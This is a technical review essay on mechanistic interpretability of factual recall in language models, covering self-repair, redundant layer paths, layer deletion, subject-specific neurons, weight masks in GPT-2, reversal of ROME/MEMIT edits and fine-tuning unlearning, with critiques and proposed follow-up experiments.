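An experimenter who damages one layer to see how the answer changes usually assumes that nothing else in the model can take over. If a second set of layers can supply the same fact, damaging the first set will have little effect, and the experimenter will underestimate what it normally does. Suppose layer 6 raises the logit of "restaurant" by 4, and layer 9 adds the same amount whenever layer 6 does not. Deleting either layer alone changes nothing, while deleting both lowers the logit by 4. It would also make little sense to say that the model keeps the fact in just one of them.

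Most of the evidence that several sets of layers can supply the same fact comes from models with seven or eight billion parameters, though one study of repair after damage included GPT-2 small and medium.

### Repair after damage

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for redundancy in a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance at the last token. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and recompute the later layers.

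For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the later layers also lose information they might have used. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more than usual. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Replacing the output of a middle layer that adds 2 to the answer's logit would therefore lower the logit by only about 0.6.

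Researchers had already found similar "backup heads" in GPT-2 small and suggested that they came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues found their effect in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from several model families, including GPT-2 small and medium, and tested the models on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct word's logit rose after the removal.

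Possibly 30 per cent of the repair came from the final normalisation, which divides the last vector by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and the remaining logits grow:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 15, the head had added 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The rescaling offsets more than half of the loss, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. But it also raises a rival word's logit from 13 to 13.26. The correct word's lead shrinks from 2 to 1.53, compared with 1.50 without the rescaling, so this part of the repair does little to preserve the answer's probability.

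Neither study shows that a model stores a fact twice. Attention layers 18 and 20 may both read the same vector at the subject's position. If so, the model has a second way to transfer the fact but only one source for it. Testing for redundancy in the source requires intervening on the subject itself.

### A path for Angela Merkel

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for a small set of layers that could process the subject's vectors well enough for the model to give the right answer. They call such a set a minimal path if removing any of its layers stops the model from answering correctly. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model, they used 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly with a single token.

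One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". They first looked for the layer after which the vectors for "Angela Merkel" need no more processing. If $h_\ell$ stands for these vectors after layer $\ell$, they copied them into every later layer:

$$h_k \leftarrow h_\ell \quad \text{for every } k > \ell$$

They call this locking. Later tokens can still attend to the subject at any layer, but its vectors are always the same. In the Merkel example, the model still answered "German" when the subject was locked at layer 9, but not when it was locked any earlier.

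The researchers then tested which of the layers up to that point the model needed. They ran the prompt "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English", and saved the activations. Then they returned to the Merkel prompt and sent Merkel's starting vectors directly into a higher layer. The layers in between received the Gates vectors, so any information other tokens took from those layers was about Gates.

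The search always tries to skip as many layers as possible. Layer 4 was the highest layer where Merkel's starting vectors could enter and still give "German". Sending them straight into layer 5 made the model answer "English". From the output of layer 4, the longest jump that worked was to layer 8. The search continues until locking the latest output is enough to keep the answer, or it reaches the limit, here layer 9.

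To find an alternative path, Hochman and colleagues removed that limit and let the search use any layer. The search tends to choose long jumps, so without the limit it usually uses later layers. For the Merkel prompt, it found a second, deeper path that also gave "German". The table shows the averages for all prompts.

| | Llama, first path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, first path | Qwen, alternative |
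|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer (counted from 0) | 4.6 | 13.9 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| Layers used | 4.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.5 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

(The second row leaves out the embedding, which the paper counts as a step. The paper calls the last row the average skip size, but in the first three columns it equals the total number of layers skipped per path. In the fourth, the same subtraction gives 9.6.)

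Only 33.1 per cent of Llama's first paths skip any layer, compared with 78.6 per cent of Qwen's. The other two thirds of Llama's first paths use every layer from the bottom up to where the path ends, so "non-contiguous" describes Qwen's paths much better. The search found an alternative path, usually a deeper one, for 80.1 per cent of Llama's prompts and 82.7 per cent of Qwen's. For about a third of the prompts in each model, joining the beginning of the first path to the end of the alternative made another working path.

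### Does a second path mean a second copy?

The path lengths alone don't establish Hochman and colleagues' conclusion that models store facts redundantly and spread them over several layers. A layer can be essential without storing the fact, because it joins "Angela" to "Merkel" or puts the vector into a form that the next layer can use. One layer in a path of five might therefore hold the whole association between Merkel and German. The alternative path only has to differ from the first one somewhere, so both could include that layer.

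Their follow-up tests suggest that many of the paths don't build a complete answer at the subject's position. In these tests, they kept only the path's final vector, put it into all later layers and gave every earlier layer the Gates activations. The model then failed for 44.5 per cent of Llama's first paths and 76.6 per cent of its alternatives, and for 56.1 and 76.9 per cent of Qwen's. So in most of the alternatives, other tokens also need information about Merkel from earlier in the path.

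Some of the lookup may happen at those other tokens. Geva and colleagues found attention heads in the upper layers of GPT-2 XL whose weights pair subjects directly with answers. If Llama has similar heads, a deep alternative path might only need to preserve Merkel's identity until it reaches them.

The depth of the alternative sets of layers also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received an earlier Merkel vector instead of the Gates activations, the sets were about as large but ended later, at layer 17.7 in Llama and 20.9 in Qwen. Hochman and colleagues suggest that the conflicting information about Gates had caused the model to compute the answer in earlier layers.

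Another concern is that the search tries many jumps and accepts any that leaves the right word ranked first. It would help to run the same search for a wrong answer, such as "French", and count how often it succeeds. The existing results are good evidence that both models can reach an answer through different sequences of layers when an experimenter forces them to. As Hochman and colleagues acknowledge, it is unknown whether the models use the deeper sequences in normal operation.

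They also offer an explanation for Hase and colleagues' finding that causal tracing doesn't identify the best layer to edit. If the subject has to pass through several steps, an edit can succeed at any of them, wherever the association is stored.

### Removing whole layers

A cruder test is to remove a whole layer and connect the layers on either side. Most models still work surprisingly well after this. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that only the first layer was crucial and that deleting any other single layer barely raised perplexity. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their prediction accuracy without retraining. Models with more layers were more robust.

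Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed many consecutive layers at once. They chose the block whose input and output vectors were most similar, which was usually deep in the model but didn't include the last layer. They then fine-tuned the model a little to compensate for the removal. As they removed more layers, accuracy on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed almost level and then fell suddenly to chance. Llama 2 models reached that point after losing 45 to 55 per cent of their layers, Mistral 7B after 35 per cent, Phi-2 after 25 per cent and Qwen models after 20 per cent.

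This need not contradict the masking result, in which small deletions in GPT-2's upper half suppressed chosen facts, because the two methods remove different things. Bayazit and colleagues' masks remove weights that the target facts need and leave the rest of each layer running. Removing a whole layer also removes whatever it contributes against the right answer.

The tests differ as well. In the invented example near the start, deleting a few weights cut the probability of "restaurant" from 34 to 4 per cent. If the question had been multiple choice, with the options "restaurant", "map" and "vehicle", the damaged model would still have chosen correctly. A multiple-choice score can therefore stay level while the model becomes much less likely to produce the answer. Similarly, Gromov and colleagues found that the loss on ordinary text rose steadily with every layer they removed, even where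 MMLU accuracy didn't change.

They infer that early layers probably play a critical role in storing knowledge, but they also say it is an open question whether knowledge is spread across the model's layers. As with the masks, removing early layers may do harm only because much else in the model depends on them.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, tested how much the scoring method affects which layers seem important. They removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and scored the same MMLU questions in different ways. When they compared the likelihoods of the answer choices, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle or deep layers also caused large drops in the score.

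Song and colleagues nevertheless conclude that knowledge and retrieval are concentrated in shallow components. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing an early layer lowered the score by up to 30 percentage points on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a text, and by up to 80 points on a task of finding the value paired with a key. Removing later layers made almost no difference. But they scored these tests by likelihood, the method that made deeper layers look unimportant on MMLU. Key-value tasks also normally list the pairs in the prompt, so they are weak evidence about facts learned in training.

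HellaSwag may not measure knowledge. Gromov and colleagues treat it as a reasoning test, and when they removed deep layers from Llama 2 70B, the score fell no matter how many they removed. They removed blocks of layers, while the other group removed single layers, so both results may be correct even though they support opposite descriptions of the deeper layers.

Song and colleagues also tried the key-value task on the older Llama 1 7B, where removing some middle layers, notably 8 and 10, did reduce accuracy. They suggest that smaller models may spread retrieval more widely. Size is an unlikely reason, since Llama 1 7B has 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 has 8 billion. Differences in training seem more plausible, and GPT-2's training differs from Llama 3.1's more than Llama 1's does.

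### Neurons that identify a subject

If several layers process a subject, a single neuron could still matter a great deal by telling them which subject it is. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for such neurons in seven models, using 200 well-known people, places, works and other subjects. For each subject they wrote varied prompts, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They then ranked the neurons by

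$$\frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

where $z$ is the neuron's activation relative to its normal level on unrelated prompts. A neuron with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 64, and one with the same mean but a standard deviation of 4 scores 16. The score favours neurons that respond strongly to the name whatever the prompt asks about it.

In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99 per cent of the subjects. Yona and colleagues tested these neurons by multiplying their activations by a negative number. When they multiplied the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3, the score for facts about him fell from 1 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. By their criteria, 131 of the 200 neurons had a specific effect of this kind. But reversing a neuron is more drastic than removing it, because it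 makes the neuron write the opposite of its usual output. The result shows that a reversed neuron can block recall, but it is only weak evidence that normal recall needs that neuron.

In the second, more impressive test, they replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average vector of all the subjects, and then activated one neuron. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name. Activating the subject's own neuron put the correct answer among the top five tokens in 63.3 per cent of cases, compared with 1.8 per cent for another subject's neuron. They chose the strength of the activation separately for each subject, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, so the success rate is probably an overestimate.

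These neurons seem to identify a subject for later layers rather than contain the facts about it. Yona and colleagues found one neuron for "Barack Obama" across misspellings and another for "Paris" across several languages, so these neurons aren't tied to one spelling. But their full list also gives the same neuron for Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, for Troy and Helen of Troy, and for Japan and the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the search uses only the last token of the name, so at least some of the neurons respond to a word that several subjects share.

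The effect was much weaker in other families. The table shows how many of the 200 neurons passed the suppression test and how many of those also passed the activation test.

| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo 7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 |

In the four models outside the Qwen family, the top neurons were also generally deeper and more spread out. Even Qwen3 8B gave weaker results than Qwen2.5. So there is good evidence that a single early neuron gives access to a subject's facts in one model and its instruction-tuned version, but not yet in language models generally.

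### GPT-type and Qwen-type models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* contrasts early MLPs in GPT-type models with early attention in Qwen-type models, based on 17 models and 100 correctly completed facts for each. The 17 models include all four sizes of GPT-2, so the study is the most direct link between GPT-2 and its successors.

The contrast appeared when the experimenters restored clean activations at the last subject token, a test in which Llama behaved like GPT-2. They then started from a restored state, put the corrupted output back into the attention or MLP layers where the effects were most concentrated, and measured how much of the restored effect disappeared.

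| Model | Attention corrupted | MLP corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

On this test, attention matters more in GPT-2 XL than in the Qwen-type models, which is the reverse of the study's main conclusion. The paper's explanation is that information can travel through other attention layers when one is blocked. Redundancy would produce this pattern, because if two layers are equivalent, restoring either one brings the answer back, while corrupting either one has little effect. But the experiment didn't block both, so the explanation remains a guess.

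A third test zeroed the outputs of five neighbouring layers and counted how many of the model's top 50 words were related to the subject. Zeroing early attention lowered this count substantially in most Qwen models and in Llama 3.2 3B, while Llama 3.1 8B depended on early MLPs. Reliance on early attention or early MLPs therefore doesn't divide exactly by model family. GPT-2 versions also differ, since restoring early attention had a significant effect in GPT-2 large but not in the small and medium versions.

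The DeepSeek models are existing Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained further, and in the restoration test each kept the pattern of the model it started from. The difference therefore probably comes from the original model's design or its first training, though the study can't separate the two.

### What carries over to GPT-2?

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair, in which later components compensate for a removed one, in GPT-2 small and medium. A small effect from removing one of GPT-2's attention heads is therefore poor evidence that the head is unimportant. There is also direct evidence from GPT-2 that early MLPs at the subject's position play a role in recalling facts, though GPT-2 large is a partial exception.

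The depths of Hochman and colleagues' paths don't carry over to GPT-2 XL. Llama's first paths end after an average of 18 per cent of the layers and Qwen's after 25 per cent. In GPT-2 XL, both would fall within the first 12 blocks, but the MLP window with the strongest effect in Meng and colleagues' tracing starts at block 13. Either GPT-2 XL finishes processing the subject later than these models do, or locking and tracing measure different things. Running the locking test on GPT-2 XL, with facts that it completes correctly, would show which explanation is right.

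The layer-removal figures are an even poorer guide to GPT-2 small. It has only 12 blocks, so each one does a larger share of the computation, and Lad and colleagues found that models with fewer layers were less robust. Yona and colleagues did not test GPT-2 for subject neurons, and the weak results outside the Qwen family give little reason to assume it has them.

The masks also don't show whether GPT-2 has more than one route to a fact. Masks from different seeds suppress the same facts with mostly different weights, so recall can be broken in many ways. But this could happen even if each fact had only one route, because different masks could break that route at different points. If two separate routes could each supply a fact, a mask would have to break both.

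An experimenter could distinguish these cases by damaging two sets of GPT-2's layers separately and then together. If damaging either set alone lowers the answer's log-probability by 0.1, but damaging both lowers it by 2, then each set can largely make up for the loss of the other. Log-probability would also be a better measure for the category facts in the masking study than Hochman and colleagues' requirement that the right word come first, because even undamaged GPT-2 small seldom ranks those words first.

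## Does deleting upper-layer weights erase a fact or block its expression?

Bayazit and colleagues' masks delete weights from GPT-2 small, making it less likely to complete "A cafe is a" with "restaurant". A mask has erased this fact if the deleted weights held the association between cafes and restaurants, but has blocked its expression if the association is elsewhere, such as in blocks 0 to 5, and the deleted weights only helped carry it to the output. A mask can also do some of both.

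The two hypotheses make different predictions about the damaged model:

| Test | If the mask erased the fact | If the mask blocked its expression |
|---|---|---|
| Probing blocks 0–5 | The answer isn't there, and wasn't there before the deletion | The answer is still there |
| Retraining the model on other material | The fact stays lost | The fact can return |
| Asking in other wordings | Every wording suffers | Some wordings may still work |

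The last test is informative only if the model can still complete the fact in some wordings, because a mask that damages a head used by every wording would block the fact in all of them even if the model still stored it. The paraphrase results for GPT-2 small slightly favor blocking, since the deletion reduced the correct word's probability much less in new wordings than in the training ones. But this is weak evidence, because the model could barely complete these facts in the new wordings even before the deletion.

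### Reading the fact below the mask

Probing the lower blocks would be the most direct test, and it needs no new masks. The mask can't change blocks 0 to 5, and nothing in the upper blocks feeds back into them. If $x_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ on entry to block $\ell$ in the intact model, and $\tilde x_i^{\ell}$ is the same vector in the masked model, then for any prompt

$$\tilde x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell} \qquad \text{for } \ell = 0, 1, \dots, 6$$

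A probe can read the same information from these vectors before and after the deletion, so an experimenter would only have to probe the intact model, at the position of "cafe" on entry to block 6, using facts left out of the probe's training. If the probe could pick out "restaurant", the mask would not have erased that information. Bayazit and colleagues judge their masks by the model's output and by fine-tuning, which doesn't show whether the information is still in these vectors.

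Any probe may succeed by computing the last step itself, or fail because only the upper blocks can decode the vector.

It would therefore help to repeat the probe after every later block in both models. If "restaurant" becomes readable at the position of "cafe" after block 7 in the intact model but never in the masked one, the mask has removed a step that helps supply the fact. If it stays readable there but no longer appears at the last token, the mask has blocked its transfer.

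### Fine-tuning GPT-2 after the deletion

Bayazit and colleagues tested what retraining could bring back, using CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of five-option multiple-choice questions drawn from ConceptNet. The concept in each question has the same relation to four of the options, and crowd workers wrote the fifth.

For 363 of the 1,221 test questions, Bayazit and colleagues could identify a matching ConceptNet triplet with a single-token answer. They trained masks on GPT-2 small to suppress these triplets, with other ConceptNet triplets as controls. They then trained the masked models on the benchmark's training questions in three ways:

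- Head tuning trains only a new classifier, which reads the model's last vector and chooses an option. GPT-2 itself stays frozen.
- LoRA adds small trainable matrices to every block, while GPT-2's original weights stay frozen.
- Full fine-tuning can change every weight, including the deleted ones, which start at zero.

The table gives percentage accuracy on the 363 questions, averaged over three seeds, and the change in percentage points after each kind of deletion. The last column is the difference between the learned weight mask and random deletion.

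| Training method | Intact model | Random weights | Neuron mask | Weight mask | Weight mask minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head tuning | 37.19 | −3.21 | −6.61 | −14.42 | −11.21 |
| LoRA | 48.67 | −1.75 | +1.28 | −3.95 | −2.20 |
| Full fine-tuning | 42.79 | +2.39 | +1.47 | −3.60 | −5.99 |

With head tuning, the weight mask lowers accuracy to 22.8 per cent, barely better than guessing. Both hypotheses predict this, because the classifier can use only what reaches the last vector.

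The loss is much smaller when training can change the model's internal weights. This fits the view that deletion at least partly blocks the expression of facts. The training questions differ from the test questions, so they shouldn't directly teach the suppressed facts, but they can teach GPT-2 to use information it still has. The pattern is stronger with the neuron masks. After LoRA or full fine-tuning, the models with deleted neurons did slightly better than the intact one. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that the knowledge either survived or came back during training.

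But the pattern is less clear when we compare the weight mask with random deletion. The gap is 11.21 points with head tuning, 2.20 with LoRA and 5.99 with full fine-tuning, so it doesn't shrink steadily as more of the model becomes trainable. The 2.20-point gap is also only eight questions, and the standard error of a single accuracy score on 363 questions is about 2.6 points.

The remaining loss may not be specific to the suppressed facts either. The published scores for the whole test set imply that the weight mask also lowered accuracy on the other 858 questions, by 3.6 points with head tuning, 2.2 with LoRA and 5.8 with full fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning, the mask did more harm to these questions than to the targeted ones. Only head tuning shows a large loss specific to the targeted questions.

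Bayazit and colleagues checked specificity by randomly splitting the 363 questions into two halves with no triplets in common. They trained a mask on the facts for one half and tested the model on both halves, using head tuning and LoRA. Accuracy averaged 3.6 points lower on the half whose facts they had suppressed. This is evidence that the mask affects particular facts, but the difference amounts to six or seven questions per half.

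The benchmark can't distinguish recovery from relearning, because GPT-2 may relearn some of what it lost from training questions about related concepts. Because the test is multiple-choice, a model can also pick the right option without being able to produce the answer. A cleaner test would briefly retrain the masked model on text unrelated to the target facts, then test it again on the original prompts. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* that light fine-tuning often recovers knowledge that other models seemed to have forgotten.

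### Does tracing show where to edit?

If a fact were stored in one place, changing the weights there should work better than changing them elsewhere. Hase and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, which has 28 blocks, using 652 facts the model completed correctly. Their main editing method was ROME, which Meng and colleagues developed alongside causal tracing. ROME changes the second matrix of one MLP so that the model gives a new, false answer for a chosen subject.

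For each fact, they edited the model at nine different layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by how far it raised the probability $p$ of the false answer:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises the probability of the false answer from 2 to 95 per cent scores 0.95. The tracing effect was also measured at each layer, as the share of the lost probability that returned when five neighbouring MLPs were restored.

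Facts with a strong tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to rewrite there, as they would be if tracing showed where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. In a regression across all the layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

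One problem is that ROME worked well at almost every layer. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues' other experiments partly answer this objection. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on one or five layers and other goals, such as lowering the probability of the true answer, which is close to what a mask does. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. A check on GPT-2 XL supported the main result.

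Tracing did best on an artificial task that added noise to the subject, as in causal tracing, and trained the model to give the right answer anyway. Even there, tracing explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information gathered in others. They think many layers could store a fact, and some happen to. Hochman and colleagues give a more specific explanation, that an edit can work at any necessary stage of recall. On either account, causal tracing can correctly locate information even when an edit or deletion succeeds elsewhere.

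Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, defend localisation but target the components that look up a fact. Methods that trace effects on the output also find components that only extract the answer, so for facts about sports they use probes to help locate the lookup MLPs. They hypothesise that edits at this stage are more robust, because knowledge left in the residual stream could still reach the output by another route. If GPT-2 looks up a fact below block 6, a mask over the upper half would leave this possibility open.

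All these studies share the problem that nobody knows independently where a pretrained model stores a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that using an attribution method to define the true location would be circular, since it would show only whether two methods agree. It avoids this by choosing the storage location before the model sees the data.

A similar experiment could test the masks. One could teach GPT-2 small some invented facts by training only blocks 2 to 4, then try to suppress those facts with a mask over blocks 6 to 11. If the mask suppressed them as well as it suppresses WordNet facts, the success of an upper-half mask would be almost no evidence of where a fact is stored.

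### Edits that one mask can undo

Direct evidence shows that a change to the weights can hide a fact without destroying it. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used masks to reverse edits by ROME and by MEMIT, a related method that can change thousands of facts at once by editing several layers. After an edit, a model might say that Marie Curie discovered krypton. The mask deletes some of the edited weights, which is meant to make "radium" more probable than "krypton" again.

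They trained one mask on many edits at once. For ROME, they used 3,000 separate edits, each with its own edited matrix, and the mask had to delete the same positions in all of them. Training rewarded masks that restored the original answer and kept the model's output close to that of the unedited model, and it penalised masks that deleted more than 10 per cent of the weights. They then applied the mask to new edits.

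| Editing method | Model | Weights deleted in the masked layer | Training edits reversed | New edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% |

The mask had never seen the original answers to the new edits, so that information must have survived elsewhere in the model or in the weights that remained. The mask could have learned to favour common answers to the ten relations in training, but it also reversed 77 per cent of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL for ten new relations. (In Llama the figure was 59 per cent.)

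"Reversed" is a fairly lenient standard, because the original answer only has to become more probable than the false one. Before editing, GPT-2 XL assigned the original answers an average probability of 4.5 per cent. A stricter measure is whether the masked model's top prediction matches the unedited model's, which it did for 77 per cent of new ROME edits in GPT-2 XL. Masking only partly repaired the model. Perplexity on ordinary text was 17.8 before editing, 44.5 after a ROME edit and 25.7 after masking.

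To find out how the edits worked, Holmov and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how much each sublayer added to the answer's logit. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised the edited MLP's contribution from 0.13 to 4.55. Attention in later layers contributed far more to the false answer than it normally would to the true one, while the later MLPs' contributions changed little. The mask removed the spike in the edited MLP and most of the extra contribution from attention.

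They conclude that the edits succeed by drawing excessive attention to the new answer, which suppresses the original fact without overwriting it. The evidence that the original fact survives is strong, but the role of attention is less certain. The mask deletes MLP weights, so attention falls because the MLP's signal has been removed. Reducing the extra attention while leaving the edited MLP alone would show whether the edit depends on that attention.

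In another experiment, the mask stayed active while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent. ROME evidently relies on the masked weights, but it can still make some edits without them.

These results don't transfer directly to Bayazit and colleagues' masks. ROME adds a matrix to the existing weights:

$$\hat W = W + u v^\top$$

where $u$ and $v$ are vectors chosen for the new fact. The original matrix $W$ is still part of the sum, so it isn't surprising that its contents can reappear. Setting a weight to zero leaves nothing underneath. What does carry over is that a model can stop giving an answer while keeping the information it needs to give it.

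### What unlearning changes in the weights

Unlearning methods are meant to make a model forget chosen material, usually by fine-tuning. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested whether two such methods remove knowledge or change how the model retrieves it. They made LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B each forget ten well-known concepts, such as Harry Potter, then restored parts of the original model in windows of five layers.

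Hong and colleagues separately restored the values in the MLPs, the coefficients that determine how much of each value a layer adds, and the attention outputs. They scored recovery by comparing the logits with those of the original model:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{error after restoring}}{\text{error before restoring}}$$

The error is the mean squared difference between the two sets of logits. If unlearning produced an error of 4 and a restoration reduced it to 0.8, the recovery score would be 0.8.

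Restoring the values recovered almost nothing, with scores below 0.001 at every depth. Restoring attention outputs in the middle or deeper layers gave scores above 0.3. Restoring the coefficients in only the last two or three layers gave scores of 0.8 or more, and restoring both coefficients and attention outputs gave a peak score above 0.9.

The high score for the last layers is partly expected, because the restored coefficients come from a run of the original model, which could still produce the answer, and restoring them just before the output largely restores the output itself. The near-zero score for the values is more informative. It suggests that fine-tuning left the values almost unchanged and mostly changed how the model used them. If the values contain the facts, then the facts survived fine-tuning. Restoring the values in all layers at once would still be a useful test, because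 small changes spread over the whole model might matter together.

Deleting weights can remove knowledge that fine-tuning mostly suppresses. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) looked for vectors in the weights that encode particular concepts. It reports that existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed them when the model ran, whereas deleting the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made it harder to recover through adversarial attacks. So we can't assume from the fine-tuning results that Bayazit and colleagues' masks only block facts. If some of the deleted weights encoded the target facts, the masks may have erased part of them.

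Whether unlearning needs to target a particular part of the model is a separate question. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, conclude from controlled experiments that removing knowledge doesn't depend mainly on finding the right parameters, contrary to what many methods assume. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, changing randomly selected regions can work as well as changing targeted ones.

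This is consistent with the masking study, where random deletion hardly suppressed the target facts, because in the unlearning experiments only the region was random, and training still determined what to change within it. The equivalent test for GPT-2 would be to train a mask that can delete only from a random half of the weights across all 12 blocks. If this mask suppressed facts as well as the upper-half mask does, the upper half would have no special role.

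Unlearning seems to work worse in some regions of a model than in others. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) found that it gave poor results when it could change only the last two layers, and suggests that effective forgetting needs deeper or more widely distributed changes. Bayazit and colleagues got the strongest suppression from masks over the top quarter of GPT-2 small, but they did not check how easily the facts would return. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats evidence about location as only one input in choosing which weights to update.

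Hong and colleagues' approach would suit a masked GPT-2 well, because the experimenter knows exactly which weights are missing. One could restore only the deleted weights in the second MLP matrices, which hold the values, and measure the probability of "restaurant", then repeat the test with only the attention weights. If restoring the MLP weights recovered the answer and restoring the attention weights didn't, the mask had probably removed part of the association. If restoring the attention weights was enough, the mask had probably blocked the transfer, although some heads may hold associations of their own. Because the deletions work in combination, one would also need to compare each result with the effect of restoring the same number of deleted weights chosen at random.
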